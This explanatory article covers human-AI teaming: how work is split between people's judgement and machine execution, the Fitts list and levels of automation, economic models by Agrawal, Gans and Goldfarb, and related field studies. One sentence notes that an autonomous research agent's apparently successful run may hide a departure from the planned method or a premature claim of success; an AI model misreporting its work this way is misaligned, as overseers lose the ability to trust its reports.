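# Human-AI teaming: dividing judgement and execution between people and machines

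## What people and machines each contribute to a piece of work

Human-AI teaming is work that people and artificial intelligence systems do jointly. For example, a doctor may read scans alongside a diagnostic program, or a programmer may check code that they asked an AI system to write. Engineers have studied how to divide jobs between people and machines, which they call function allocation, since the middle of the twentieth century, at first in aviation. Economists came to the subject later, and they mostly ask how the value of a person's skills changes when a machine does part of the work cheaply.

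Much of the recent interest is in a division of work where the machine handles execution and the person supplies judgement. Execution means carrying out work that somebody has chosen, such as calculating, drafting, coding or operating equipment. Judgement means deciding what is worth attempting, what each possible outcome is worth, and which action to take.

### The parts of a decision

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) splits human activity into five parts: data, prediction, judgement, action and outcome. In its example of a visit to the doctor, X-rays and blood tests are the data. The prediction is the diagnosis, with a forecast of what each treatment would do. Judgement is weighing those forecasts against the patient's age, family and feelings about side effects. The treatment is the action, and the recovery is the outcome.

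Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define prediction as using existing data to fill in missing information. This includes forecasting, but also diagnosis, where the disease is already there. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018), they define judgement as determining payoffs, that is, working out how good or bad each result would be.

Software development is a good example of the split. Suppose customers of a small online shop complain that their discount codes sometimes disappear at checkout. The data are the complaints, the error logs and the existing code. The developer who maintains the website decides to fix the fault this week, ahead of a redesign that the marketing department wants, and writes a short specification saying that a discount code should survive if the customer leaves the page and comes back, but must never apply twice. Most of the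 judgement in the job goes into that specification, because somebody has to decide which error the shop would rather risk. A lost discount annoys a customer, while a double discount loses money on the sale.

The developer then gives the specification to a coding agent, an AI system that can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results without a person directing each step. The agent searches for the likely cause (a prediction), writes a fix, runs the tests, and revises the fix when a test fails. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's shared code that shows the new lines beside the old ones. Other people can comment on the pull request, ask for revisions, reject it, or merge (accept) it, which makes the new lines part of the shared code.

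Before merging, the developer has to judge whether the result is good enough, and the specification covers only part of that judgement. For example, the agent might have stored the discount codes in the customer's browser, where a shopper with some skill could edit them, even though every test passes. The developer has to notice the weakness and decide whether it matters for a shop of this size. In the days after the merge, complaints may fall or new ones may come in, and these results inform the next decision.

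In this example the machine does nearly all of the action and a good part of the prediction, while the person makes the judgements at the start and the end. The shop could technically let the agent merge its own work. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a framework for research that people and AI systems do together, distinguishes the activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority to turn a contribution into a consequential decision. Here the agent is the actor for the coding, and the developer has the authority to merge.

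### Complements and substitutes

A machine substitutes for a skill if it makes the skill less valuable, and complements it if it makes the skill more valuable. Agrawal and Goldfarb illustrate both with the camera. Once semiconductors had made arithmetic cheap, photography moved from chemistry to computation, which raised demand for digital camera components and made film chemicals less valuable.

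The same point applies to the developer. Suppose the shop has ten ideas for changes to its site. Five would each bring in $500, and the other five would each lose the shop $600 by driving customers away. Only a person with good judgement can tell which are which. Writing a change by hand costs $400.

A person with good judgement builds the five good changes and clears $100 on each, or $500 in all. A person without it does better to build nothing, because an idea picked at random loses money on average even before the cost of coding. Good judgement is therefore worth $500 to the shop. If a coding agent writes each change for $20, the five good changes clear $480 each, or $2,400 in all, and picking at random still loses money. The agent complements the developer's judgement, raising its value from $500 to $2,400, and substitutes for the developer's coding, lowering the most anyone would pay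 for a hand-written change of the same quality from $400 to $20.

But this depends heavily on how much damage the bad ideas do. If the five bad ideas were useless but harmless, the shop could have the agent build all ten for $200, collect $2,500, and clear $2,300 without any judgement. Choosing well would then add only $100, less than the $500 it was worth when coding was expensive. Cheap execution can make judgement more valuable where mistakes do a lot of damage and less valuable where a shop can afford to try everything, and the formal models of judgement depend on conditions like these.

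Another difficulty is that the border between judgement and prediction moves. Agrawal and Goldfarb concede that some judgement tasks will become series of predictions, and they give self-driving vehicles as an example. Engineers once tried to program the vehicles with a rule for every situation. They made progress on city streets after they instead collected data from millions of miles of human driving and trained a system to predict what a human driver would do. A reader commented beneath the essay that judgement complements a machine that predicts the state of the world, but that a machine that predicts the person's own action is a substitute for judgement. A coding agent with access to the shop's past decisions might well guess that the owner fears double discounts more than lost ones. It has much less evidence to use when the owner faces a kind of choice the shop has never made.

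### Tools, predictors and agents

How much a machine can take over also depends on what sort of machine it is. For most of their history, computers have followed instructions. In his lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the labour economist David Autor starts from the Jacquard loom of 1801 and describes a computer as a device that carries out routine tasks somebody has been able to write down as rules. He puts the fall in the cost of computing between 1940 and 2006 at seven trillion-fold, but computers still needed rules to follow. People know a great deal that they cannot spell out, such as how to recognise a face, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Design software also follows rules. In an example from *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), a product designer thinks of an improvement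 and the software does the drawing and the calculation.

Predictive machines learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rule. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues described a pen-like camera for use during brain surgery. It predicts whether a patch of tissue is cancerous, with more than 90% accuracy, and the surgeon decides whether to cut. Drafting can be divided in the same way. Google's Smart Reply predicted three possible answers to an incoming email, and the user picked one or wrote something else. In 2018, within weeks of Google making it the default for 1.4 billion Gmail accounts, it was generating 10% of all Gmail responses.

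An agent working on a long task takes many actions between one human decision and the next, which blurs the division of labour in a way that the surgeon's camera does not. When the agent in the shop example put the discount codes in the customer's browser, it made a security decision that the developer had not thought to raise. Any long task involves small choices like this, and the person finds out about them, if at all, when reviewing the result.

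### How engineers posed the question

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. It contained eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list, about what people and the machines of the day each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) includes the full list. The list rated people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. It rated machines better at responding quickly and precisely, performing repetitive tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning from rules to cases (which includes computation), and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the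 list implies that each function should go to whichever side performs it better.

The human column of Fitts's list has not held up well. By 2011, as de Winter and Dodou noted, machine learning had given computers a form of reasoning from cases, and statistical prediction was competing with human judgement. Fitts and his co-authors had allowed for this, writing that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. In 1962 Fitts went further and called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He argued that if people understood how a person performs a function, they could presumably build a machine to do it as well or better. An entry in the human column, including judgement, is therefore only a function that psychologists have yet to explain.

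Other critics, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, objected to the idea of swapping one part for another. They argued that people and computers do not have fixed strengths, because introducing a computer creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who work with it. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list still describes fairly well which functions end up automated, and that its critics do not explicitly say how to decide whether a given function should be. Both points seem partly right. Comparing abilities is a reasonable place to start, but a developer who reviews code all day is doing a different job from one who writes it, and may lose skill at writing it. The 1951 report similarly warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control.

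The Fitts list assigns each function entirely to either people or machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a finer division, the ten levels of automation, while studying underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. At the lowest level, the person does everything. As the levels rise, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then acts on its recommendation if the person approves. Higher still, it acts unless the person objects in time, or acts first and reports afterwards. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the person. An agent that opens a pull request and waits for approval is near the middle of this scale, while one that merges its own change and posts a note about it is well above that.

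A single scale can't show when a team automates one stage of a job heavily and another hardly at all. As Zheng and colleagues recount, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens later separated four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it) and let each have its own level of automation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that a system can have a great deal of both automation and human control, questioning the assumption that more automation must mean less control. The shop's developer has something like this combination, because the agent does all the typing but no change reaches customers without the developer's consent.

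From about 2000, another line of research treated the machine as a teammate and examined what it would need to be a good one. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that the machine must be observable, so that people can see what it is doing and what it will do next, and directable, so that they can easily redirect it when they see a need. Work on the design of joint activity, including *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), added that the machine must be predictable, so that people can rely on its behaviour when they plan their own. For a coding agent, a readable record of its commands helps make it observable. A stop button and the ability to give it new instructions partway through a task make it directable. It is predictable if it never rewrites the payment system when asked to repair discount codes.

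Klein, Woods and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people's agreement to work together is usually tacit, and that they rely on subtle signals to show whether they are still keeping to it. A machine gives no such signals unless its designers build them in.

### What economics adds

The engineering tradition covers abilities and control at length but rarely covers cost. Yet people will often give a job to a machine that does it slightly worse than a person if the machine costs a hundredth as much. Lower costs also change how much of the work people want done. Agrawal and Goldfarb expect cheaper diagnosis to lead to more frequent diagnosis, which would find more early-stage conditions and require more decisions about treatment.

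A person's skill can lose market value even when their ability has not changed. London taxi drivers used to spend two to four years learning the city's addresses and the shortest routes between them. Navigation apps then gave much the same knowledge to anyone with a phone. Agrawal and colleagues observe that the drivers were as skilled as before but had lost much of their competitive advantage. The same paper shows how a machine's effect can depend on who made the decisions before it was introduced. Nine occupations in a US government database include the task of answering routine correspondence. An executive assistant typically drafts replies for someone else to approve, so a program that drafts them replaces that part of the assistant's work. In the other eight occupations, which include loan clerks and medical secretaries, the worker may use the same program and still decide what to send.

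Incentives also affect how much effort people contribute. In the 2025 model of Agrawal and colleagues, a person with a better tool chooses to put less effort into each improvement and still ends up better off. That is a sensible response, but it becomes a worry when the person saves effort by checking less.

By late 2026, the work AI carries out goes well beyond drafting replies. In science, according to Zheng and colleagues, current systems retrieve literature, write and debug code, analyse data, generate hypotheses, design experiments, operate tools and help write reports. Some join these steps together. The AI Scientist system runs from the first idea through experiment and analysis to a manuscript, and autonomous chemistry laboratories connect the computing to physical experiments. Another system, AutoResearchClaw, can move through the stages of a research project by itself and stop at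 set checkpoints, where a researcher decides whether it continues. A finished run that looks successful may still hide a departure from the planned method, weak use of evidence, or a premature claim of success.

Dividing work between people and machines means deciding which parts the machine should do alone, who should settle each case, and who should check the result. The usual way to value the human share is to ask, as Autor does in his lecture, whether anyone would miss the workers if they all stayed at home for a day. His answer is yes, as long as some of the tasks still need them. A team organised around an AI system can ask the same about the machine. It may break down, or somebody outside the team may switch it off, as happened to users of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in 2026. The team can also ask how it would divide the work during such an outage, when a developer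 who has spent a year writing specifications would have to write the code.

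## What judgement is worth when execution is cheap

In the online shop example, cheap coding made good judgement more valuable when bad ideas did damage and less valuable when they were harmless. In several papers, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have studied which effect to expect. In their 2018 models, AI provides better predictions, while their 2025 model also covers tools that carry out the work.

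### Better predictions and the cost of knowing what you want

Economists usually assume that a decision-maker knows how good or bad each outcome would be. Agrawal and colleagues dropped this assumption in the first of their 2018 models, where judgement takes time and effort. In their radiology example, a program gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Somebody still has to decide how bad it would be to do an unnecessary biopsy or to leave a cancer alone.

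In the model, a person chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky action that might turn out better or worse. There are two possible states of the world, and prediction reveals which one is coming. The person uses judgement to learn how the risky action would turn out in one state, and can then do the same for the other.

Suppose the shop's owner is considering a big sale next month. Usual prices would earn $6,000 for certain, while the sale would earn either $10,000 or nothing. The month is equally likely to be busy or quiet. In a busy month, the sale might win new customers or overwhelm the warehouse. In a quiet month, it might clear old stock or give away the profit margin. Until the owner has thought it through, the odds of success are even in either kind of month.

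Without a forecast or any thought, the owner keeps the usual prices, because the sale earns only $5,000 on average. A perfect forecast alone doesn't help, because the sale still earns $5,000 on average even if the owner knows the month will be busy. Now suppose the owner can think through either case instantly. Without a forecast, the sale is worth running only if it would succeed in both kinds of month. That happens a quarter of the time, so the owner can expect $7,000. With a forecast, the sale only has to suit the coming month, which happens half the time, so the owner can expect $8,000.

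The forecast is worth nothing to an owner with no judgement and $1,000 to one with perfect judgement. The model also covers the levels of judgement in between. Thinking delays the decision, which reduces the payoff, so the model uses a single number for the average share of the payoff left after the owner has worked out one case.

| Share of the payoff left after working out one case | Best result without a forecast | Best result with a forecast | What the forecast adds |
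|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| 80% | $6,000 | $6,400 | $400 |
| 94% | $6,354 | $7,520 | $1,166 |
| 100% | $7,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |

For most of this range, better judgement makes the forecast more valuable, so the two are complements. Near the top, they become substitutes. An owner who thinks very fast has time to work out both cases, and part of the forecast's value is that it makes working out the second case unnecessary. That benefit shrinks as the owner thinks faster. Agrawal and colleagues summarise their result as complementarity so long as judgement isn't too difficult, but their proof also requires that it isn't too easy.

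A companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), separates judgement that finds a hidden benefit from judgement that finds a hidden cost. A shop owner with no forecast would keep the usual prices, so discovering a hidden cost of a sale changes nothing, while discovering a hidden benefit might change the owner's mind. Once a good forecast has persuaded the owner to run the sale, only a hidden cost can change the decision. Better prediction therefore lowers the value of spotting hidden benefits and raises the value of spotting hidden costs. For somebody equally good at both, judgement complements prediction only if the risky action's possible loss is more than twice its possible gain, both measured against the safe action. A sale that might gain the shop $4,000 or lose it $6,000 doesn't meet that condition.

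The two papers differ on which kind of machine suits a person with good judgement. In the first, better judgement makes accurate predictions more valuable relative to frequent ones. In the companion paper, someone who is good at finding hidden costs may do better with a machine that predicts more often but less accurately, because their judgement partly protects them from its errors.

### A model of tools that do the work

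The 2025 model follows one person improving a piece of work over several rounds. Each round, the person may notice something to improve, decides how hard to work on it, and then tries to get some value from the result. The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | For the shop's developer |
|---|---|---|
| γ0 and γ | Opportunity judgement: the chance of spotting a first improvement (γ0) and each later one (γ) | Noticing that discount codes disappear |
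| e | Effort put into execution | Time spent coding and testing |
| s | Execution skill | Ability to write code |
| θ | Quality of the tool | How good the coding agent is |
| Δ | Value of a successful improvement | Sales the shop no longer loses |
| α | Payoff judgement: the chance of turning a success into that value | Recognising whether a fix will do, and using it well |
| δ | Discount factor: what a gain next round is worth compared with the same gain now | How far the shop minds waiting |

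An attempt succeeds with probability p, which depends on skill multiplied by effort (se) and on the tool. It has a cost c. The expected net value of one opportunity is therefore

M = p × α × Δ − c.

The person gets this value in the first round with probability γ0. A second round requires another opportunity, and its value arrives later, so it counts for δγ times as much as the first. A third counts for δγ times as much again. Adding up all the possible rounds gives

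V = γ0M / (1 − δγ).

The work ends the first time the person fails to spot anything to improve. With δ = 0.9 and γ0 = γ, a person with γ = 0.5 gets a total of 0.91M, and one with γ = 0.8 gets 2.86M.

Agrawal and colleagues define a tool by two properties. For any given level of effort, it makes success more likely, lowers the cost of the attempt, or both. It also reduces how much extra effort adds to the chance of success, relative to the cost of that extra effort, so people put in less. They are still better off with the tool, because they would benefit even if they kept their effort the same, and they would change it only if the new level suited them at least as well.

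The paper works through a special case with p = √(se + θ) and a cost of e. The person then chooses effort to maximise αΔ√(se + θ) − e. More effort is worthwhile until the chance of success reaches αΔs/2, which gives

e = α²Δ²s/4 − θ/s and M = α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s.

Suppose α = 0.8, Δ = 2.4 and the tool has θ = 0.2. A developer with full skill (s = 1) puts in 0.92 units of effort without the tool and 0.72 with it, while M rises from 0.92 to 1.12, a gain of 0.2 per opportunity. A developer with half the skill (s = 0.5) cuts effort from 0.46 to 0.06, while M rises from 0.46 to 0.86. The less skilled developer gains 0.4, twice as much, because the tool replaces work that would have taken them twice the effort it takes the fully skilled developer.

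The totals also depend on how often each developer finds something to do. Here are four developers with the same payoff judgement and δ = 0.9:

| Execution skill s | Opportunity judgement γ | Total value without the tool | Total value with the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.63 | 3.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.32 | 2.46 | 1.14 |

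The tool is most helpful to people who see plenty to improve but aren't very good at doing it, and least helpful to skilled coders who rarely notice what needs doing.

### Why opportunity judgement and payoff judgement behave differently

In this model, opportunity judgement always complements the tool. The tool adds something to every opportunity, so a person who finds more opportunities benefits more often. This result follows fairly directly from the assumption that γ is fixed, which means the tool never finds an opportunity itself. Agrawal and colleagues note that the effect on total effort could change if it did. For example, a coding agent that read the shop's error logs every morning and proposed repairs could raise a developer's γ from 0.5 to 0.8. The developer's total value would then match that of an equally skilled colleague who already had a γ of 0.8, and the agent would be substituting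 for the colleague's talent for finding opportunities.

How the tool changes the value of payoff judgement depends on how much people reduce their effort. Payoff judgement, the ability to get value from a success, is worth more when successes are more common. The tool makes success more likely at any given effort, but people also put in less effort. In the special case, these two effects cancel exactly. The fully skilled developer succeeds 96% of the time with or without the tool, so the whole benefit is the saved effort, which is worth the same whatever the developer's payoff judgement. This is why α doesn't appear in the θ/s that the tool adds.

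The balance can also go either way. In the paper's example of diagnosis, each extra unit of effort is harder for a doctor than the last. A doctor with an AI diagnostic tool puts in less effort, but the tool more than makes up for it, so the diagnoses improve. A doctor who knows how to treat the disease gains more from this than one who doesn't. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that such tools should go first to doctors with the knowledge and authority to act on a diagnosis.

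The opposite case would be a careful developer who gets 95% of fixes right by hand. With a coding agent and a quick look at its work, the developer gets 90% right and decides that the free afternoon is worth the extra failures. Those failures are a bigger loss to someone who would have made good use of every success. A developer with excellent payoff judgement therefore gains less from this agent than one with poor payoff judgement, though both are better off.

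In the 2025 model's "opportunity judgement", an opportunity is a piece of work that nobody would otherwise have started. This differs from the "hidden opportunities" in the 2018 companion paper, which are unnoticed benefits of an action already under consideration, such as the sale. Better prediction makes finding those hidden opportunities less valuable.

### Who gains, and what happens to inequality

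If people earn in proportion to the value they produce, as the 2025 paper assumes, a better tool affects the spread of earnings in two ways. It narrows gaps by giving more to people with less execution skill, and it widens them by multiplying whatever people gain from finding more opportunities. Agrawal and colleagues show that if people differ a lot in skill and only a little in opportunity judgement, inequality falls at first as tools improve and later rises.

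The four developers in the table differ so much in opportunity judgement that the variance of their earnings rises as soon as they get a tool. If their values of γ were 0.55 and 0.7 instead, the variance would fall until θ reached about 0.11 and then rise.

The paper also derives a fall and then a rise in inequality among workers who have identical judgement and differ only in skill, but this part looks like a mistake. The tool adds θ/s only while the worker is still making some effort. For the less skilled developers in the table, optimal effort reaches zero when θ is about 0.23. Beyond that point the formula implies negative effort, and the weaker worker eventually overtakes the stronger one. If effort instead stops at zero, the weaker worker catches up but never gets ahead, so any later rise in inequality has to come from differences in judgement.

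Whether the tool increases inequality also depends on how inequality is measured. With the tool, the gap in output between the best and worst of the four developers grows from 2.21 to 2.42, but the ratio falls from 6.3 to 4.1. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that relative inequality can fall while absolute inequality rises. Most people who worry about wage inequality mean something closer to the ratio, and its fall in this example weakens the second half of the story.

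They use the fall and rise to explain why computers seem to have increased inequality while most studies of AI find that it narrows gaps between workers. In their account, computers have reached the stage where differences in judgement dominate, and AI has not. They also argue that studies estimating which jobs AI will change from lists of tasks mostly measure the loss of value in execution, because such lists rarely include noticing that something could be improved. Their explanation for the contrast between computers and AI is reasonable, but the two technologies also took over different tasks from different people, which could explain the contrast without any later stage.

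### Evidence from call centres, businesses and debates

In the best-known study of AI narrowing gaps between workers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined a company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, the study covered 5,179 agents, and the benefits went mainly to newer and less skilled ones. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour on average.

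The assistant seems to have spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) interprets the call-centre evidence this way, and also reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, where AI may have disrupted the top agents' work. This matches the model's prediction that tools substitute for execution skill. But knowing what to say to an angry customer also takes some judgement. If the assistant learned that from the best agents, it was supplying judgement as well.

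The randomised experiment *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* compared people with more and less education on a general task. Without AI, the more educated group did better by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was 0.139 standard deviations, about a quarter as large. The researchers interpret this as AI narrowing differences in execution.

Results look different when people have to decide what to do with the machine's output. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. The team's account for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives more detail. From May to November 2023, half of the owners could ask an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 any business question on WhatsApp. The other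 half got an online training guide. Four in five owners had never used generative AI.

The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically significant effect on average revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser, while owners who had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the struggling owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, while the successful ones picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

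This looks like payoff judgement, because everyone got ideas from the machine and the difference lay in which ones they used. But the difference may have other causes, since an owner who is short of money may have fewer options, and past performance reflects location and luck as well as ability. Otis and colleagues have also changed their explanation. In the 2024 version, they suggested that the struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems.

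The trial is also a problem for the 2025 model, in which a tool can never leave its user worse off. A failed improvement in the model wastes only the effort put into it, whereas a bad price cut loses money. Agrawal and colleagues understate the Kenyan result when they describe it as AI advice failing to help the lowest performers. Their diagnosis example does allow for harm, since a doctor may treat the wrong disease. A general model that also allowed for harm might give payoff judgement a larger role.

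The study that comes closest to measuring different skills is *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024), which used a debating competition for 142 students at two Spanish universities in March and April 2023. After a first round without AI, a random half of the students got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the remaining debates. The students argued one-on-one about policy questions such as rent control, with 15 minutes to prepare for each debate. Three expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored the recording of each debate.

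On average, ChatGPT raised scores by 2.2%, which was not statistically significant. Among students on merit scholarships, those with ChatGPT scored 12% higher than those without it, while for everyone else the difference was 1.7% and not significant. The pattern was similar when students were split by their first-round scores, with the top half gaining 5.2% and the bottom half gaining nothing.

The judges gave separate marks for clarity, credibility of evidence, rhetoric, refutation and superiority of arguments. ChatGPT helped the weaker students only with clarity, while the stronger ones improved in the other four. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects execution and the rest reflect judgement, so ChatGPT replaced the students' execution and complemented their judgement. This is plausible for credibility, since a student has to decide which of ChatGPT's claims to trust, but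 less convincing for rhetoric, which is largely a matter of delivery. Roldán-Monés instead explains the pattern by suggesting that strong students get more out of ChatGPT when they can't simply copy its answers.

None of these experiments measures opportunity judgement separately from payoff judgement. The debaters couldn't choose their topics, so they had little chance to show whether they could spot something worth doing. The Kenyan owners could ask about anything, but the adviser also suggested opportunities to them. The best hint about opportunity judgement comes from research on scientists after Microsoft released the Kinect, a cheap motion-sensing device. Agrawal and colleagues recount that specialists in machine vision then published less, while generalists who could see new uses for the device gained more. A cleaner test would give AI to a random half of the participants and, separately,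 give a random half a list of problems worth solving. If the 2025 model is right, the AI should help people with the list more.

### Can a machine supply the judgement?

All of this assumes, as the first 2018 model does, that judgement stays with people. Agrawal and colleagues write that working out payoffs requires human understanding and "is not a prediction problem". Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia, likewise concludes in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019) that judgement "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". In Prat's example of university admissions, a machine can learn from past students to predict an applicant's grades. But the university also wants graduates who will be inspiring, ethical and good for its reputation decades later, and nobody is sure how grades relate to that.

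Agrawal and colleagues are less sure in the companion paper. They point out that each time a person overrules a machine, the decision becomes data the machine can learn from. But they also see obstacles to this learning. Some situations are too rare to learn from, privacy keeps some of the relevant data out of reach, and workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to spoil its training.

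Goldfarb returned to the question in 2026 in *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an episode of Justified Posteriors, the podcast hosted by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin. He said he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He accepted that with enough data a machine can learn to predict judgement, in which case people "move up the stack" to broader decisions. He credited this idea to Prat's comment, though the published version of that comment argues nearly the opposite. He thinks there are limits because the data may never be sufficient, people's tastes change, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. Fradkin replied that the last limit applies to people too.

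Goldfarb argues that the judgement that remains is mostly about what to do when the machine might be wrong. Even if a model is right 99.99% of the time, somebody has to decide whether to rely on it, pay for a better one or take precautions. Fradkin suggested that the model might already be able to make that decision too. Goldfarb also argues that if machines exist to serve people, they will always need information about what people want.

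Part of the disagreement is about what counts as judgement. In the 2018 model, the word covers both working out what an action would lead to and deciding how much one minds. In the owner's question about the sale, whether a busy month would swamp the warehouse counts as judgement, though a machine with the shop's order history could probably forecast it. But a machine's guess at how far the owner would disappoint customers for an extra $4,000 is right only if the owner would agree with it. Prat's admissions example also mixes the two. Predicting what becomes of graduates is hard for people and machines alike, but the university's members have to settle what the university is for.

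Goldfarb is probably right that people will always have some say over what they want, but that is little guide to how much of their time it will take or how much anyone will pay for it. If a machine can work out most consequences and most preferences, one owner could direct work that now needs many people's judgement. In the 2025 model, if a machine gave everyone high values of γ and α, people with excellent judgement would be paid no more than anyone else.

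### Whose judgement

The models so far have a single decision-maker with a single set of payoffs. The economist Maximilian Kasy questions both this and the idea of AI as information in *Book review* (2026), which discusses a textbook by Gans that treats AI as a source of signals for a human decision-maker. Kasy praises the book's attention to judgement, but observes that computer scientists instead start by specifying an objective, a set of possible actions and some sources of information. They then build an algorithm that chooses the action, typically with no person involved. On that view, people exercise judgement when they write the objective, before the algorithm is applied to any particular case.

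Kasy also argues that people disagree about the objective, and that the question is whose objectives an algorithm pursues. Social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximise engagement, and ultimately advertising revenue, while the public may care more about mental health or democracy. An engineer with better judgement about payoffs wouldn't resolve this conflict.

In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb warned that an organisation choosing an AI vendor hands that vendor some of its judgement about what matters, and should work out its own goals before the vendor talks it into different ones. He described an executive at a large healthcare organisation who hears from 20 or more vendors a week and chooses one or two. Much of the executive's skill lies in knowing which decisions colleagues will give up and who has the power to resist. Goldfarb also acknowledged that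 a few companies could gain extraordinary power as AI spreads the judgements built into their models.

The models can account for an organisation that picks a vendor badly because it misjudges its own payoffs, but not for two people who understand the payoffs perfectly and still disagree. In the shop, the owner may want a sale that the warehouse staff dread, and a better forecast of how busy the staff will be might only make the argument worse.

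## When to automate fully and when to keep a person in the work

Every model in the previous section keeps a person in the work. The shop could instead remove the developer and let an agent look for faults, repair them and merge its own changes overnight. That would be full automation, where a machine does the task alone, following judgements that a person made in advance. In assisted work, a person does the task with the machine's help and can change course along the way.

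### The automation condition

Agrawal and colleagues (2025) treat full automation as trading flexibility for consistency and low cost. Whoever sets up an automated system has to decide beforehand what counts as an opportunity and what to do with a result, so the system applies only a fraction of the judgement a person would apply to each case. They call this fraction ρ (rho), and it can differ between opportunity judgement and payoff judgement. If a developer would spot a further improvement 80% of the time and ρ is 0.9, the automated system spots one 72% of the time.

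This loss compounds because a missed opportunity also ends the work. In the previous section, a person with γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 got 2.86 times the net value of one opportunity. For the automated system, the multiple is 0.72 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.72) = 2.05.

The system has to earn 2.86 / 2.05 = 1.40 times as much per opportunity to break even, or 40% more than the person with a tool. In general, automation is worthwhile if

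ρ × (1 − δγ) / (1 − δργ) × (system's net value per opportunity / person's net value per opportunity) > 1.

The penalty grows with the number of rounds the work would normally go through. This table gives the extra value per opportunity that the system needs, again with δ = 0.9:

| ρ for opportunities | Work with a single round | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 20% | 40% |
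| 0.7 | 43% | 78% | 153% |

Weaker payoff judgement makes the extra value even harder to earn. The fully skilled developer from the previous section, who has a tool and succeeds 96% of the time, nets 1.12 per opportunity after spending 0.72 on effort. The automated system needs to net 1.57. If it succeeds just as often but has a ρ of 0.9 for payoff judgement too, it collects 1.66 before costs, so it has to run for less than 0.09 per attempt, about an eighth of what the developer spends on effort.

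Agrawal and colleagues call this a formidable challenge for automation, but it may not be one for software, since the shop's agent in the first section wrote a change for a twentieth of the price of a hand-written one. The bigger worry is that an average like 0.9 could describe either a system that is slightly worse than the developer in every case or one that is just as good in nine cases and disastrous in the tenth. The model treats the two alike because it leaves out harm, which was also the problem with applying it to the Kenyan trial.

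### Do better tools delay automation?

Agrawal and colleagues conclude from this condition that advances in these tools might reduce full automation, which they call a paradox. A better tool raises what a person nets from each opportunity, so an automated system must net more to be the better choice.

The argument works if the automated system does not improve. In the example above, doubling the quality of the tool (θ from 0.2 to 0.4) raises the developer's net value per opportunity from 1.12 to 1.32, and the automated system would then be the worse choice even if it were free to run. But a coding assistant and an unattended agent often use the same underlying model, so improving one usually improves the other. If both values of ρ rise from 0.9 to about 0.94 while the tool improves, automation is as attractive as before. If they rise to 0.97, the system can cost up to 0.32 per attempt and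 still be the better choice. Whether there is a paradox depends on whether the tool or the automated system improves faster, and the paper gives no estimate of ρ for any real job.

The model also counts the developer's effort on execution as a cost but treats noticing faults and assessing fixes as free. As the tool takes over more of the execution, the developer's cost in the model falls almost to zero, though the shop would still have to pay someone to notice faults and assess fixes. With the original tool, charging 0.3 per opportunity for that time would raise the most the automated system could cost from 0.09 to 0.51.

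The paper's historical examples also give little reason to think that better AI makes automation rarer, though they fit the automation condition well. AT&T did fully automate telephone switching, although it took nearly 100 years. Cash machines increased the number of people working in retail banking, but they took over only one of tellers' tasks. The paper's example of successful full automation is fraud detection, where the judgement needed is small and stable.

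### Paying for the last few points of accuracy

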